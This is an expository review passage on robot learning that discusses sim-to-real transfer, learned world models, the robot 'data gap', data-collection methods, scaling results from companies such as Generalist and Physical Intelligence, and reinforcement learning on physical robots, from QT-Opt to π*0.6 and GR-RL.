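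This explanation is plausible, but some walking policies transfer badly to real robots. *LoComposition* (2026) compares two policies for the Unitree Go2, one trained with a penalty for using energy. The policy without the penalty handled harder terrain in simulation. On the real robot, both policies crossed flat ground in all five attempts, but the one without the penalty failed all five attempts at a course with 10- and 20-centimetre platforms and a ramp. A simulated control delay of 20 milliseconds almost tripled that policy's speed error but raised the other's by just over a third, so the policy without the penalty evidently depended more on the motors responding promptly.

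Flight policies trained in simulation don't automatically transfer to the real world either. In Kaufmann and colleagues' simulated tests with realistic errors, a policy trained with domain randomisation but no real flight data could not complete a single lap.

But some handling tasks transfer well. *Physical AI* reports that a VLA trained only on InternData-A1, a collection of 630,000 simulated trajectories, matched π0, a leading VLA of the same design trained mostly on real robot data.

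Real2Render2Real produces robot training data without simulating collisions or forces. It copies an object's path from one video of a person and renders thousands of images of a robot moving the object along similar paths. Policies trained on these images matched policies trained on 150 teleoperated demonstrations. The method works only if the object's path is all that matters, so it cannot teach a robot how hard to press.

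A policy trained in simulation tends to transfer to a real robot if its success depends on things that simulators get right, such as shape and position, or if the robot can correct for the simulator's errors as it moves. Moving a mug from one shelf to another usually meets the first condition, and walking usually meets the second. Pushing a stiff plug into a socket depends on forces that simulators get wrong, and a bad attempt can jam the plug or bend its pins. The mug and the plug are both tasks for hands, so dividing tasks into those for legs and those for hands is too crude to predict which policies will transfer.

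### Learned world models as simulators

Engineers can write a simulator's equations only for effects they understand, but a world model can learn from video how cloth folds. Some systems combine a conventional simulator with a learned model. In one such system, the simulator computes the physics and Cosmos-Transfer, one of NVIDIA's Cosmos models, turns the simulator's plain images into realistic video. This step can introduce errors, such as moving a cupboard handle by a few centimetres while restyling the kitchen, so that the robot's recorded grasp no longer matches the video.

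Genie 3, in which SIMA 2 practised, generates the whole scene and keeps it consistent for several minutes. It has no explicit list of objects and physical settings, so engineers cannot look up a cup's friction or change it. They can only compare what Genie 3 predicts with what happens in reality. That comparison may be enough for an agent learning to find its way around a city, but it gives little assurance that the simulated forces on a gripper are accurate.

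World models trained on successful demonstrations also tend to predict success too often, because their training data contains few failures, such as a cup slipping. PlayWorld, a 2026 project, addresses this by training the world model on a robot's undirected play, which includes slips, collisions and near misses. Errors still build up over long predictions, and a policy can learn to exploit them, as it can in an ordinary simulator.

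Some of these models have produced measurable gains on physical robots. DreamGen (2025) adapted a video model to a humanoid and used it to generate videos of the robot doing new tasks. Another network inferred which action would lead from each frame to the next, and the policy learned from the resulting videos and actions by imitation rather than RL. The humanoid had teleoperation data for only one pick-and-place task in one place, but it learned 22 new behaviours, some of which it performed in unfamiliar surroundings.

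VLAW, the 2026 method mentioned earlier, uses a robot's own attempts to improve a world model, then uses the model to generate more attempts for training. *Physical AI* reports that success on a real robot rose by 39.2 percentage points over the original policy. But it rose by only 11.6 per cent over a policy trained on the successful real attempts alone, so less than a third of the improvement came from the world model. This gain is still useful because it required no extra robot time. The result suggests that, for now, these models increase what a robot can learn from real data but do not replace that data.

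### Whether simulation will displace data collection

At the Conference on Robot Learning in November 2026, ChinaTalk met start-ups betting that simulated physics would become good and cheap enough to beat recorded data. One entrepreneur predicted that "none of these data collection companies will exist next year."

InternData-A1 reports that, on four tasks whose simulated and real versions closely matched, fewer than 1,600 simulated examples were as useful as 200 real ones. Simulation is therefore cheaper for those tasks if a simulated example costs less than an eighth as much as a real one, and once the scene exists, another example costs almost nothing. Tasks that depend more on contact would need more simulated examples to replace each real one.

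Building simulated scenes takes a lot of work, but general-purpose models have begun to do it. In one 2026 experiment, an agent running GPT-6 Astra turned video of a robot's workspace into a MuJoCo scene, then wrote and tested a control program there. It succeeded at 10 of 18 tasks in simulation, and at 8 of those 10 on real robots. This is an early example of what the digital-first argument predicts.

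The same models do badly on harder tests. In Video2World, agents must reconstruct both a scene and the behaviour in it from a video. GPT-6 Astra recovered the shapes of objects better than any other agent, but it completed only 10.7 per cent of the tasks. A reconstruction can look right but behave wrongly, for example if a cupboard's hinge is in the wrong place. The best agent completed 25.5 per cent of the tasks, compared with 58.8 per cent for reconstructions made with human help.

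Many people who build simulators do not expect them to replace real data. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue for large-scale simulation at the Chinese company JD in *Building a Scalable, Reproducible, Evaluatable, and Closed-Loop Simulation Environment Foundation*. They point out that real robots rarely encounter the unusual failures that matter most for safety. But they call real robot data "irreplaceable" and want to use it to calibrate the simulator and check the results. In July 2026, their platform could run only one task in its new simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues see untapped potential in simulation but say it is unclear whether it will remain a major tool in robotics.

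The entrepreneur seems too confident in the forecast, at least for tasks that involve force. Developers often use real measurements, scans or images even when developing policies they describe as trained only in simulation. Better simulators could greatly reduce the amount of real data needed for each skill, but engineers would still need some to find out what their simulator had left out.

Simulating people may be harder than simulating friction. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators usually represent people as simple agents with preset movements and basic reactions. This matters little for a robot that only has to cross rubble, but it makes Sutton's objection to simulators a serious one for a robot that has to help someone out of a chair.

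## Whether enough physical data can be gathered

If simulators cannot fully replace real recordings, somebody has to collect those recordings, and researchers disagree about how quickly they can do it. According to The Robot Report, Elon Musk and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, believe that training on large amounts of data, which worked for chatbots, will produce humanoid surgeons, factory workers and butlers within a few years. Many roboticists think this will take much longer.

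### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known argument that gathering enough robot data will take a long time comes from *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), by the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Robots need video paired with motion commands, and the largest such dataset reported at the time contained about one year of it. At that rate, Goldberg writes, it would take 100,000 years to produce a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT.

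Goldberg takes his figure from a 2024 post by Kevin Black of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, but anyone can redo the sum for text. The website Live in the Future gives an estimate of 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4. A token is about three quarters of an English word, and an adult reads roughly 250 words a minute, so the reading time is

$$\frac{13 \times 10^{12} \times 0.75}{250} = 3.9 \times 10^{10}\ \text{minutes} \approx 74{,}000\ \text{years}$$

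This assumes the reader never stops. A reader who slept eight hours a night would need about 111,000 years, so Goldberg's figure is roughly right.

The target of 100,000 years is about 876 million hours. One million hours, the amount two companies claimed to have in August 2026, is about 114 years, or roughly 0.1 per cent of the target. But robots can record in parallel. A fleet of 10,000 robots working around the clock would collect a million hours in just over four days and 876 million in ten years. If the robots worked eight hours a day, they would need 30 years to reach the target.

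The 100,000 years is therefore an amount of data, and the time needed to collect it depends on how many machines are recording. Goldberg does not expect collection to take that long either. He agrees with Sutton that learning from data will eventually beat hand-built methods, and thinks the open question is when this will happen.

### What an hour of data is worth

Reading time is a strange unit for comparing text with video because it depends on how fast people read, but there is no agreed way to convert amounts of one into the other. In an hour, a person can read 15,000 words, enough for a good introduction to mechanics. An hour of video of someone folding towels takes up far more memory than that text, but it may show the same fold 60 times.

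In talks in 2024, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second. That comes to about 10¹⁵ bytes of visual data, some 50 times as much as the text used to train a large language model at the time. In later talks he used about 2 megabytes a second, which gives 10¹⁴ bytes. LeCun uses the estimate to argue that text alone will not produce human-level AI. But much of what reaches the eye is nearly identical from one moment to the next, so the number of bytes overstates how much a child can learn from seeing.

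The number of hours may be more informative. A million-hour dataset is about 60 times as long as a four-year-old's 16,000 waking hours. Yet small children handle unfamiliar objects far better than robots do, so a shortage of hours cannot be the only reason robots lag behind. Children learn by choosing what to touch and seeing what happens, which a recording of somebody else's actions doesn't allow. They also start with whatever abilities they have inherited through evolution. If engineers could build a system that learned as efficiently as a child, the existing data would be enough.

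An hour of data is also less useful when it repeats what the robot has already done. Over four years, the package-sorting robots of Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg cofounded, recorded 22 years of data while sorting more than 100 million packages, or about one for every seven seconds of data. This data is excellent for learning to sort packages, but a robot would learn very little about laundry from another million packages.

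Training on web data may reduce the need for robot data, since a model trained on millions of pictures of cups does not need robot data to learn what a cup looks like. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a Physical Intelligence model that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen. Its training data included only about 400 hours of mobile robots doing household tasks. In the first phase of training, 97.6 per cent of the examples came from other sources, such as different robots and the web.

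Black and colleagues removed these sources one at a time. Without the web data, the robot's tidying scores did not change significantly, but it became worse at picking out kinds of object it had not trained on. Without the data from other robots, it became much worse at both. The test understates the web's contribution, because every version, like most VLAs, started from a web-trained vision-language model. Still, it suggests that web data mainly helps a robot recognise things, and that the robot learns how to move largely from other robots' data. A general-purpose robot may therefore need much less than 876 million hours of robot data, but nobody yet knows how much less.

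### Four ways to collect it

Teleoperation produces the most directly useful data, because it records the commands sent to the same kind of robot that will later do the task, but it is expensive. Live in the Future estimates that a Chinese site with 200 operators, working 17 hours a day, records 40,000 short sequences, such as reaching for an object and putting it somewhere else. Labour costs $0.51 per sequence at an assumed wage of $6 an hour, or $2.55 at an American wage of $30. These rough figures leave out the cost of the robots and the building.

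At the same wages, 876 million hours of work would cost about $5 billion in China and $26 billion in the United States. The true cost would be higher, because operators do not record continuously. But $5 billion is about half of OpenAI's reported operating loss in a single quarter, so cost alone does not rule out the target. Current centres operate at a much smaller scale than the target requires. One in Beijing, with more than 150 robots, has delivered nearly 30,000 hours to outside partners, according to Humanoid.guide's *RoboMIND humanoid dataset surpasses 20 million downloads*.

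A cheaper method needs no robot. A person holds or wears a copy of a robot's gripper, fitted with a camera, and does the task directly. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*, a press report, describes one version, the "data hands" of the company Generalist, as wearable pincers. People can feel what they are holding and work at normal speed, whereas teleoperators usually feel nothing and see the scene with a delay. However, a human arm can move the gripper in ways that the robot's arm cannot. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, by topicqueue, reports that the Chinese company Xiaomi has trained a model on more than 100,000 hours of data from such grippers.

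First-person video is cheaper still, because people can wear a camera while they cook or clean. According to topicqueue, a newsletter, the parts for one open design cost less than $200. But the video contains no robot commands, so developers must estimate the position of each hand from the images, and fingers often disappear behind objects. Goldberg is pessimistic about extracting precise movements from ordinary online video, although YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it. Purpose-built cameras are more precise, and Maniformer (2026), a Chinese data company, says its equipment tracks the hands to within a centimetre. That accuracy may be enough to show a robot where to reach, but not how to push in a plug.

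Maniformer claims to have passed a million hours of data in August 2026, all of it recorded by people rather than robots. About 500,000 hours come from head-mounted cameras alone, 350,000 from head cameras combined with wrist sensors, and 150,000 from hand-held grippers. The recordings cover more than 500 tasks in over 10,000 places, so the average is at most about 2,000 hours per task. The company had delivered 20,000 recording devices. If each recorded for eight hours a day, they would collect 876 million hours in 15 years. Maniformer says physical AI will ultimately require tens of billions of hours, but it sells data, so it has a reason to give a high estimate.

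Goldberg prefers data from robots at work. He would combine learning with conventional engineering to make robots useful sooner, then use the data from their work to teach them related skills. Ambi's robots, for example, progressed from sorting packages to stacking them. Tedrake also sees data from working robots as the robotics companies' advantage. Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, has worked more than 65,000 hours for customers, according to IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing*.

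All these totals deserve some caution. In *AgiBot Unit Maniformer Debuts Data Platform to Address Embodied AI Training Bottleneck*, Hu (2026) put the industry's supply at about 500,000 hours in April 2026, but Generalist alone claimed more than 500,000 that same month. Hu also reported that Maniformer aimed to produce tens of millions of hours during the year, but it had just over one million by the end of August.

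### The argument over substitutes

Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor and cofounder of Physical Intelligence, argues in *Sporks of AGI* (2025) that using simulation, human video and hand-held grippers as cheap substitutes for robot data limits what a robot can learn. The title compares these substitutes to a spork, which combines a spoon and a fork but is not very good as either.

For each substitute, someone must decide how it corresponds to a real robot, for instance by treating a thumb and forefinger as the two sides of a gripper. The robot can then learn only behaviour that both the substitute and its own body allow. A person might roll a cup between five fingertips, which a two-fingered gripper cannot copy. Levine adds that a more capable model will be better at telling the substitute from the real thing, and so may apply less of what it learns from one to the other. Developers can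 hide the differences, but this removes information the model could have used. He concludes that substitutes should supplement a large body of real robot data, not replace it.

One reader replied that the argument is close to a tautology, since the best practice for a task is obviously the task itself. The reader thought the important question was how much real practice a robot needs, since tennis players build most of their skill through drills. Levine answered that the readers who found the essay obvious were split about evenly between thinking it obviously right and obviously wrong. Another reader pointed out that a robot with a five-fingered hand is more like a person than like a robot with a gripper, so human video might be the better source of data for it. A third doubted that stronger models would stop learning from simulation, because simulators might improve faster than the models'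 ability to tell them from reality, and suggested testing this by experiment.

Ai, Christensen and Su (2026) argue in *Intelligence Across Embodiments*, much as Levine does, that describing a task only by the gripper's path lets very different robots share data but fails when the task requires the whole body. They would prefer to train on many more kinds of robot, so that the model learns for itself what the bodies have in common.

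Levine's mechanism is plausible, but a stronger model could also learn how two bodies differ and translate between them. The reader's question about how much real practice a robot needs seems to be the right one. Levine's company collects robot data and Generalist collects data from wearable devices, so each has a commercial interest in its own answer.

### What more data has bought

Researchers try to predict the value of more data with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of training on different amounts of it. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) uses

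$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where D is the amount of general training data and L is the model's error in predicting the next action on a particular task, after further training on that task. D_c and α are constants fitted to the results. If α were 0.1, ten times as much data would cut the error by about a fifth.

Generalist trained GEN-0 on 270,000 hours of recordings and was adding 10,000 hours a week. Error fell with more data in all 16 groups of tasks it tested. Models with a billion parameters stopped improving early, while those with six or seven billion kept improving. More data also raised success rates on real robots, in tests where the evaluators did not know which model they were watching. Generalist also found that the quality and variety of the data mattered more than the volume. At 10,000 hours a week, it would take about 1,700 years to collect 876 million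 hours, although Generalist declared that "robotics is no longer limited by data".

*EgoScale* (2026) used 20,854 hours of first-person video and found a regular relation between the amount of video and the prediction error. NVIDIA (2026), which took part in the study, reports that this error correlated strongly with performance on real robots.

In the largest such effort, Dyna Robotics (2026) says it trained its DYNA-2 model on more than a million hours of human video. After further training on robot data, versions trained on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million hours of video averaged 20, 28, 45 and 53 per cent success on 14 tasks. In Dyna's scaling law for held-out human video, the exponent α is only 0.018, so a thousandfold increase in data cuts the prediction error by about 12 per cent. Evidently, a small improvement in prediction can accompany a large improvement in task success.

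Success rose by an average of only 11 percentage points for each tenfold increase in data. If that continued, it would reach 86 per cent at a billion hours. At least one task improved suddenly, although Dyna Robotics says that performance improves smoothly with every added hour. The model scored zero at turning a key in a lockbox with up to 100,000 hours of data, and 90 per cent with a million. Such jumps make it hard to predict when a robot will learn a particular job, even when the average across tasks rises smoothly.

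The best evidence for the value of variety is a controlled experiment with π0.5. Black and colleagues trained versions on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, giving each version the same number of distinct examples. Average performance in unfamiliar rooms generally improved as the number of locations grew. The 104-location version did about as well as one trained in the test rooms themselves. More locations helped without more data, as more levels did in the Procgen games.

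In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) tested variety in a different way on Physical Intelligence's next model. Removing the most varied fifth of the robot data made the model much worse at new short tasks, while removing a random fifth did much less harm. They also found that labelling each recording by speed, quality and mistakes made poor ones useful. In a laundry-folding test, adding slower and sloppier demonstrations could make an ordinary model worse, but a model trained with the labels kept improving as the data grew, because it could learn from bad attempts without copying them when asked for good work. The labels also let π0.7 learn from failures and from earlier robots' own trial and error.

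### Mastery of a few tasks

Generalist's GEN-1, released in April 2026, is the strongest evidence so far that other data can replace most robot data in training. Generalist first trained it on more than half a million hours of data from wearable devices, with no robot data, then added about one hour of robot data for each task. The company reports average success of 99 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for GEN-0 and 19 per cent for a model without the first stage. Those averages match the results for just three tasks: servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones.

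The improvement from 19 to 64 per cent is good evidence for the first stage of training. The improvement from 64 to 99 is weaker evidence for the effect of more data, because GEN-1 also had more computing power, better algorithms and some reinforcement learning. GEN-1 packs a phone in 15.5 seconds, so even with a 99 per cent success rate it would fail about twice an hour. Generalist acknowledges that some tasks need higher reliability and that GEN-1 does not reach 99 per cent on every task it has tried. Generalist has since claimed that GEN-1.5 can learn a task from as little as 12 seconds of demonstration, which would matter more than another million hours of data if it worked across many tasks.

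π0.7 is less reliable on new tasks, but it attempts a wider range of them. Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90 per cent on familiar tasks and 60 to 80 per cent on unfamiliar ones, or on familiar ones with an unfamiliar robot. In one test, a large industrial robot folded shirts although all the folding data came from other, mostly smaller robots. It succeeded 80 per cent of the time. Ten experienced teleoperators, who were also folding shirts with this robot for the first time, succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time. The robot gripped the cloth from directly above, while the people who recorded the original data had often tilted the gripper. This looks like some of the translation between bodies that Levine's argument makes difficult, although both bodies here were robots.

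Nearly all of these results come from companies that tested their own models. topicqueue points out that Dyna ran and scored its own tests and released no model, code or data, although outsiders could repeat part of the work because 27 of the 39 tasks in another of its tests come from a public dataset. JD also found that more human video kept helping, up to its largest dataset of 53,000 hours, but it too scored its own results. Agreement between separate companies is some evidence, but weaker than an independent test. Similarly, Nair argues in *Scaling Blind* that data buyers have no accepted measure for predicting whether a set of first-person recordings will produce a better robot.

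### Was the air fryer new?

In the most widely discussed result for π0.7, a robot put a sweet potato into an air fryer. The model could not do this from a single instruction, but it could when a person told it each step, such as "open the air fryer". Physical Intelligence then trained a second model on these instructions to give them in the person's place, and the robot could do the task without a person's help. The company presented this as a new task built from familiar skills. It had found only two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer in its own data, along with some recordings in DROID, a public collection of robot-arm data.

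The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* examines the DROID recording from the company's video. In the recording, a robot arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to the supposedly new task. Physical Intelligence calls the recording "quite different" from what its mobile robot did. It also concedes that nobody can say with certainty which tasks are new in such a large dataset, and argues that generalisation means recombining familiar pieces.

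The robot's body, the object and the kitchen all differed from those in the recordings, so the robot did more than replay one. But the training data included an arm putting a bottle into an air fryer, which showed what the drawer is for, and the step-by-step coaching supplied much of the plan. The result is good evidence that π0.7 can adapt a skill, but weaker evidence that it can invent one. Physical Intelligence could test this by removing every air-fryer recording, retraining the model and repeating the sweet potato task. That would be expensive for a single task, but finding tasks that nobody has recorded will become harder as datasets grow.

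## What reinforcement learning on physical robots has achieved

A robot that practises a task collects its own data, including examples of the mistakes its policy tends to make. If practice worked well enough, a shortage of demonstrations would matter much less. Practice has made physical robots faster and more reliable at particular tasks, sometimes within hours, but it is much less clear whether it makes them more generally capable.

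### Why practice is difficult on hardware

The earlier estimate of 576 one-minute attempts a day allowed for resets. On a real table, either a person has to fetch the cup from the floor or engineers have to choose a task the robot can reset by itself.

Early attempts also rarely succeed. If a gripper moving at random lifted a cup once in 10,000 attempts, a robot making 576 attempts a day would take about 17 days, on average, to get its first reward. Meanwhile, random movements could break the cup or damage the gripper. Engineers can limit how hard the arm pushes, but some tasks need a firm push.

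The robot also has to detect whether it succeeded, usually from camera images, and errors matter most when success is rare. Suppose a detector recognises every success but also mistakes 5 per cent of failures for successes. If 10 of the first 1,000 attempts succeed, the detector counts about 60 successes, of which about 50 are false, so the robot would mostly learn to repeat its failures.

Rewards can also arrive long after the actions that led to them. A robot that sends 50 commands a second and takes 200 seconds to fold a shirt sends 10,000 commands. A single label at the end, "folded" or "not folded", does not show which commands mattered. A critic network can help, but its estimates become accurate only after many attempts.

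### Google's grasping robots

In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) avoided several of these problems by training seven robot arms at Google on a convenient task, picking objects out of bins. The task almost resets itself, because the robot can drop each object back into the bin. A program detected success by comparing camera images from before and after the drop. The robots could therefore practise unattended at night and at weekends, although people changed the objects every four hours during working hours.

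The robots started with a simple hand-written program rather than random movements. It made reasonable guesses about where to grasp and succeeded in 15 to 30 per cent of attempts. The researchers switched to the learned policy once it reached 50 per cent. At each step, this policy generated 64 possible movements, scored them with a critic, generated 64 more that resembled the best six, and chose from those. It had no separate network for choosing actions.

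Over four months, the robots made 580,000 attempts in about 800 robot hours, using about 1,000 different objects. A policy trained on these attempts picked up unfamiliar objects 87 per cent of the time. The robots then made another 28,000 attempts using the policy as it was learning, which added about 5 per cent more data, and the success rate rose to 96 per cent. Kalashnikov and colleagues suggest that the new attempts quickly exposed actions that the critic had rated too highly. This supports the idea that a policy's own mistakes are especially useful data.

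The robots also learned tactics that nobody had programmed. One knocked over a ketchup bottle to make it easier to pick up, and others let go of slipping objects and gripped them again. In a harder test, a robot had 30 grasp attempts to empty a bin of 28 unfamiliar objects. It failed in three of five trials, partly because the last few objects were small and often got stuck in corners. The policy could grasp many objects it had never seen, but it had not learned any other skill.

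### Precise tasks in a few hours

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues at Berkeley, 2024) showed that robots could learn from practice much faster with human help. Tasks for its system, HIL-SERL, included inserting a memory card into a computer's motherboard, fitting a timing belt around pulleys, and flipping an object in a pan.

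For each task, an operator first steers the robot for about five minutes to collect examples of success and failure. A network trained on these examples recognises success in camera images, usually with more than 95 per cent accuracy. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot starts to practise. When it gets stuck or is about to do something harmful, the operator takes over briefly with a 3D mouse. Half of each batch of training data comes from stored demonstrations and corrections, and half from the robot's recent experience. A separate controller limits the forces so that the robot can explore safely. The operator intervenes less as the policy improves, and no longer needs to by the end of training.

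HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test attempts at every individual task. Most tasks took between one and two and a half hours of training, and the timing belt took six. Policies trained by imitation succeeded 49.7 per cent of the time on average, although for most tasks they had a similar number of demonstrations and corrections. At inserting the memory card, imitation succeeded 29 per cent of the time and took 8.3 seconds, while HIL-SERL took 4.8 seconds. The discount factor favours early rewards, which helps explain HIL-SERL's speed.

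Luo and colleagues call these speeds superhuman, but they compared the robot with policies that imitated teleoperators, not with a person inserting the card by hand. A hundred successes in a row are also consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent, which would be too high for many production lines.

Human help was essential on the harder tasks. In tests on three of the tasks, a robot with no demonstrations or corrections never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it succeeded every time at flipping the object, 48 per cent of the time at inserting the memory card, and never at assembling a car dashboard. The corrections seem to matter because they lead the robot to situations it would rarely reach by itself. Every task required training from scratch, and Luo and colleagues did not test the policies in unstructured surroundings such as homes.

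### How π∗0.6 learns from its own attempts

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, applied practice to a large VLA at Physical Intelligence. Their method, Recap, has four steps:

1. The developers train a general VLA on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then train it further on demonstrations of one task, such as making espresso.
2. The robot attempts the task. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over to correct mistakes.
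3. A second network, called the value function, learns from all the recordings to estimate how long the robot still needs to finish.
4. The developers label each action according to whether it led to more progress than the value function expected. They retrain the policy with these labels, and the robot returns to step 2.

The reward is −1 for every time step before the end, 0 for finishing successfully, and a large negative number for failing. When success is likely, the value function V therefore predicts roughly minus the number of steps remaining. The advantage of an action at step t compares what happened over the next N steps with that prediction:

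$$A_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_{t+N-1} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Here r is the reward and o is the robot's observation. Suppose the value function predicts that a robot will need another 600 steps to fold a shirt. If the prediction falls to 500 after the next 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 500 + 600 = +50, because the robot is 50 steps ahead of the original prediction. If the robot instead drops a sleeve and the prediction rises to 620, the advantage is −50 − 620 + 600 = −70.

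Each action whose advantage is above a threshold gets the text label "Advantage: positive", and the others get "Advantage: negative". Human corrections always get the positive label. The policy learns to produce each kind of action when given its label. When the robot is working, the developers give the policy the positive label, so it can learn from bad attempts without repeating them. π0.7's later labels for speed and quality serve the same purpose.

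This training looks much like imitation, but the robot's own results determine which actions it tries to repeat. It also doesn't need the action probabilities that standard RL requires and many VLAs do not provide. Amin and colleagues tried two other methods on the same data, including PPO, a widely used RL algorithm. Robots trained with either method completed far fewer shirts an hour than those trained with Recap.

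### What practice added

Amin and colleagues measure throughput, the number of successful attempts per hour. Compared with training the same model only on demonstrations, practice more than doubled throughput on making espresso and on a varied laundry task, and roughly halved the failure rate. Most of the increase in throughput probably came from speed, because cutting a robot's failure rate from, say, 20 to 10 per cent at the same speed would raise throughput by only an eighth.

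Final success rates were above 90 per cent on every task except the varied laundry, which was tested with a button-up shirt. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. Others assembled boxes for real packaging in a factory. These runs show that the policies could keep working outside short tests, but they don't measure further learning.

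The amount of practice was modest. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts, without human corrections, raised throughput by 50 per cent. Box assembly needed more practice, and each round included 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with corrections. Throughput fell after the first round before doubling by the end of the second, so a developer who stopped after one round might have concluded that practice did not work.

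Practice could also correct a specific mistake. In one test, the robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the original policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time, with no corrections or new demonstrations. This is good evidence that RL alone can fix a known fault, but the test used only one shirt and one starting position.

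Recap still depends on people to judge attempts, provide corrections and reset the scene. It also explores very little, since new behaviour comes mainly from random variation in the policy and from the experts' corrections. That may be enough to speed up a fold the robot can already do, but it is unlikely to produce a completely different way of folding.

### Lacing a shoe

*GR-RL* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025), from ByteDance, used RL to train a two-armed robot to thread a shoelace through the eyelets of a shoe, a task in which a few millimetres matter. The training started from GR-3, a VLA that succeeded 45.7 per cent of the time after imitating all the human demonstrations.

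Even experienced teleoperators hesitate and miss the eyelet, so Li and colleagues first removed the bad parts of the demonstrations. They used RL on the recordings to train a critic whose estimates rise as the robot gets closer to success. The estimates drop when the lace misses the eyelet, which shows which actions to remove. Imitating only the remaining actions raised success to 61.6 per cent. Adding mirror-image copies of the demonstrations, with the two arms swapped, raised it further to 72.7 per cent.

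The robot practised only after this. Adding random movements to the wrist would almost never thread a lace, so Li and colleagues varied the random numbers that the VLA refines into a movement. A small extra network learned to choose starting numbers that led to success, and was penalised for choosing very unusual ones. The robot therefore explored plausible movements. Its success rate fell at first and then recovered, and the final policy reached 83.3 per cent.

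Practice on the robot accounted for 10.6 of the 37.6 percentage points gained. Removing bad demonstrations helped more, although this step also used a critic trained by RL. The robot earns its reward for threading one eyelet, so the 83.3 per cent success rate may not show how often it could lace a whole shoe. If the rate is also per eyelet, a robot would thread six in a row only about a third of the time.

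The robot could handle shoes of different colours and sizes, and sometimes put the lace down to get a better grip closer to the tip. But the resulting system was specialised for lacing shoes, and Li and colleagues leave returning the improved skill to the general model for future work. They also report that the robot's behaviour could become unstable during practice.

### Whether practice helps with new tasks

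The case for embodied RL as a route to human-level AI requires practice on some tasks to make a robot better at others. The main experiments with QT-Opt, HIL-SERL, π∗0.6 and GR-RL do not test this, since they measure each robot on the task it practised. They do show some generalisation within a task. The strongest evidence is from QT-Opt, which measured success on objects that were not in the training data. The evidence from π∗0.6's unfamiliar laundry and GR-RL's different shoes comes mostly from demonstrations of what the robots could do, without a comparison showing how much of that flexibility came from practice.

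Newer methods often still train separately for each task. *ReF-HIL* (2026), which aims to use human corrections more efficiently than HIL-SERL, starts training on each of its five tasks with 20 new demonstrations and continues with corrections. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises earlier systems with human help, including some for VLAs, for using RL to learn the whole task instead of separating its stages. This criticism seems fair, because a robot plugging in a cable may need to practise the last centimetre but probably does not need to relearn how to move its arm towards the socket.

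Training a single model on what specialists learned is one way to get general ability from them. π0.7, which learned partly from earlier robots' trial and error, matched the RL-trained specialists on their tasks. This suggests that one model can retain what was learned through practice on several tasks, though not that the practice improved its performance on others. Researchers could test for such improvement by letting one copy of a general model practise ten tasks, giving a second copy an equal amount of extra demonstrations of the same tasks, and measuring both copies' success on an eleventh task before and afterwards. If the first copy improved more, practice would have taught it something beyond what demonstrations teach.

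A related test is whether a robot keeps improving for months without new human demonstrations. QT-Opt, the oldest of the four systems, came closest. Its robots gathered data over four months without teleoperated demonstrations. But the data came from several separate experiments, people kept supplying new objects, and the robots practised only grasping. Robots running π∗0.6 practised more complicated tasks, but Amin and colleagues report only a few rounds of improvement. Neither result shows a general-purpose robot that keeps learning new skills by itself.

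### Robots that learn on the job

Levine, who helped develop QT-Opt, HIL-SERL and π∗0.6, expects robots to keep improving once people use them for real work. In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, a 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a robot useful at one job gathers experience, which makes it better and lets people trust it with more jobs. He calls this a flywheel and thinks when it starts matters more than when robot development is finished. He hoped that within one or two years a robot would be doing a job people wanted done. His median estimate for robots that can run a household was five years, or about 2030.

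Levine argues that physical mistakes often provide useful feedback. A badly folded T-shirt is easy to notice and the robot can try again, while someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may never find out it was wrong. People working beside a robot also have a reason to help it. While developing π0.5, his team found that just telling the robot what to do next, such as "put the cup in the sink", provided useful training data. He also thinks household robots can start learning on the job more easily than self-driving cars, because breaking a plate is much less serious than crashing a car. A child can learn to wash dishes without constant supervision for the same reason.

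Patel objected that millions of people already use language models, yet this had not produced an obvious flywheel. Levine replied that one arguably exists, because developers study how people use their models and then improve them. But this takes a lot of human work, and Levine accepts that it is difficult to turn everyday use into a reliable training signal. Patel's objection therefore seems strong against a quick, automatic flywheel, but weaker against a gradual one in which people do much of the teaching.

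Jun Jin, a roboticist at the University of Alberta, argues in a 2026 talk, *Why General-Purpose Robots Cannot Be Pretrained*, that robots will keep meeting situations their training did not cover. A change in the lighting, the gripper or the weight of an object can make a familiar task unfamiliar, and these changes can combine in endless ways. Jin thinks pretraining and later refinement are both important, but that robots must keep improving through experience on the job.

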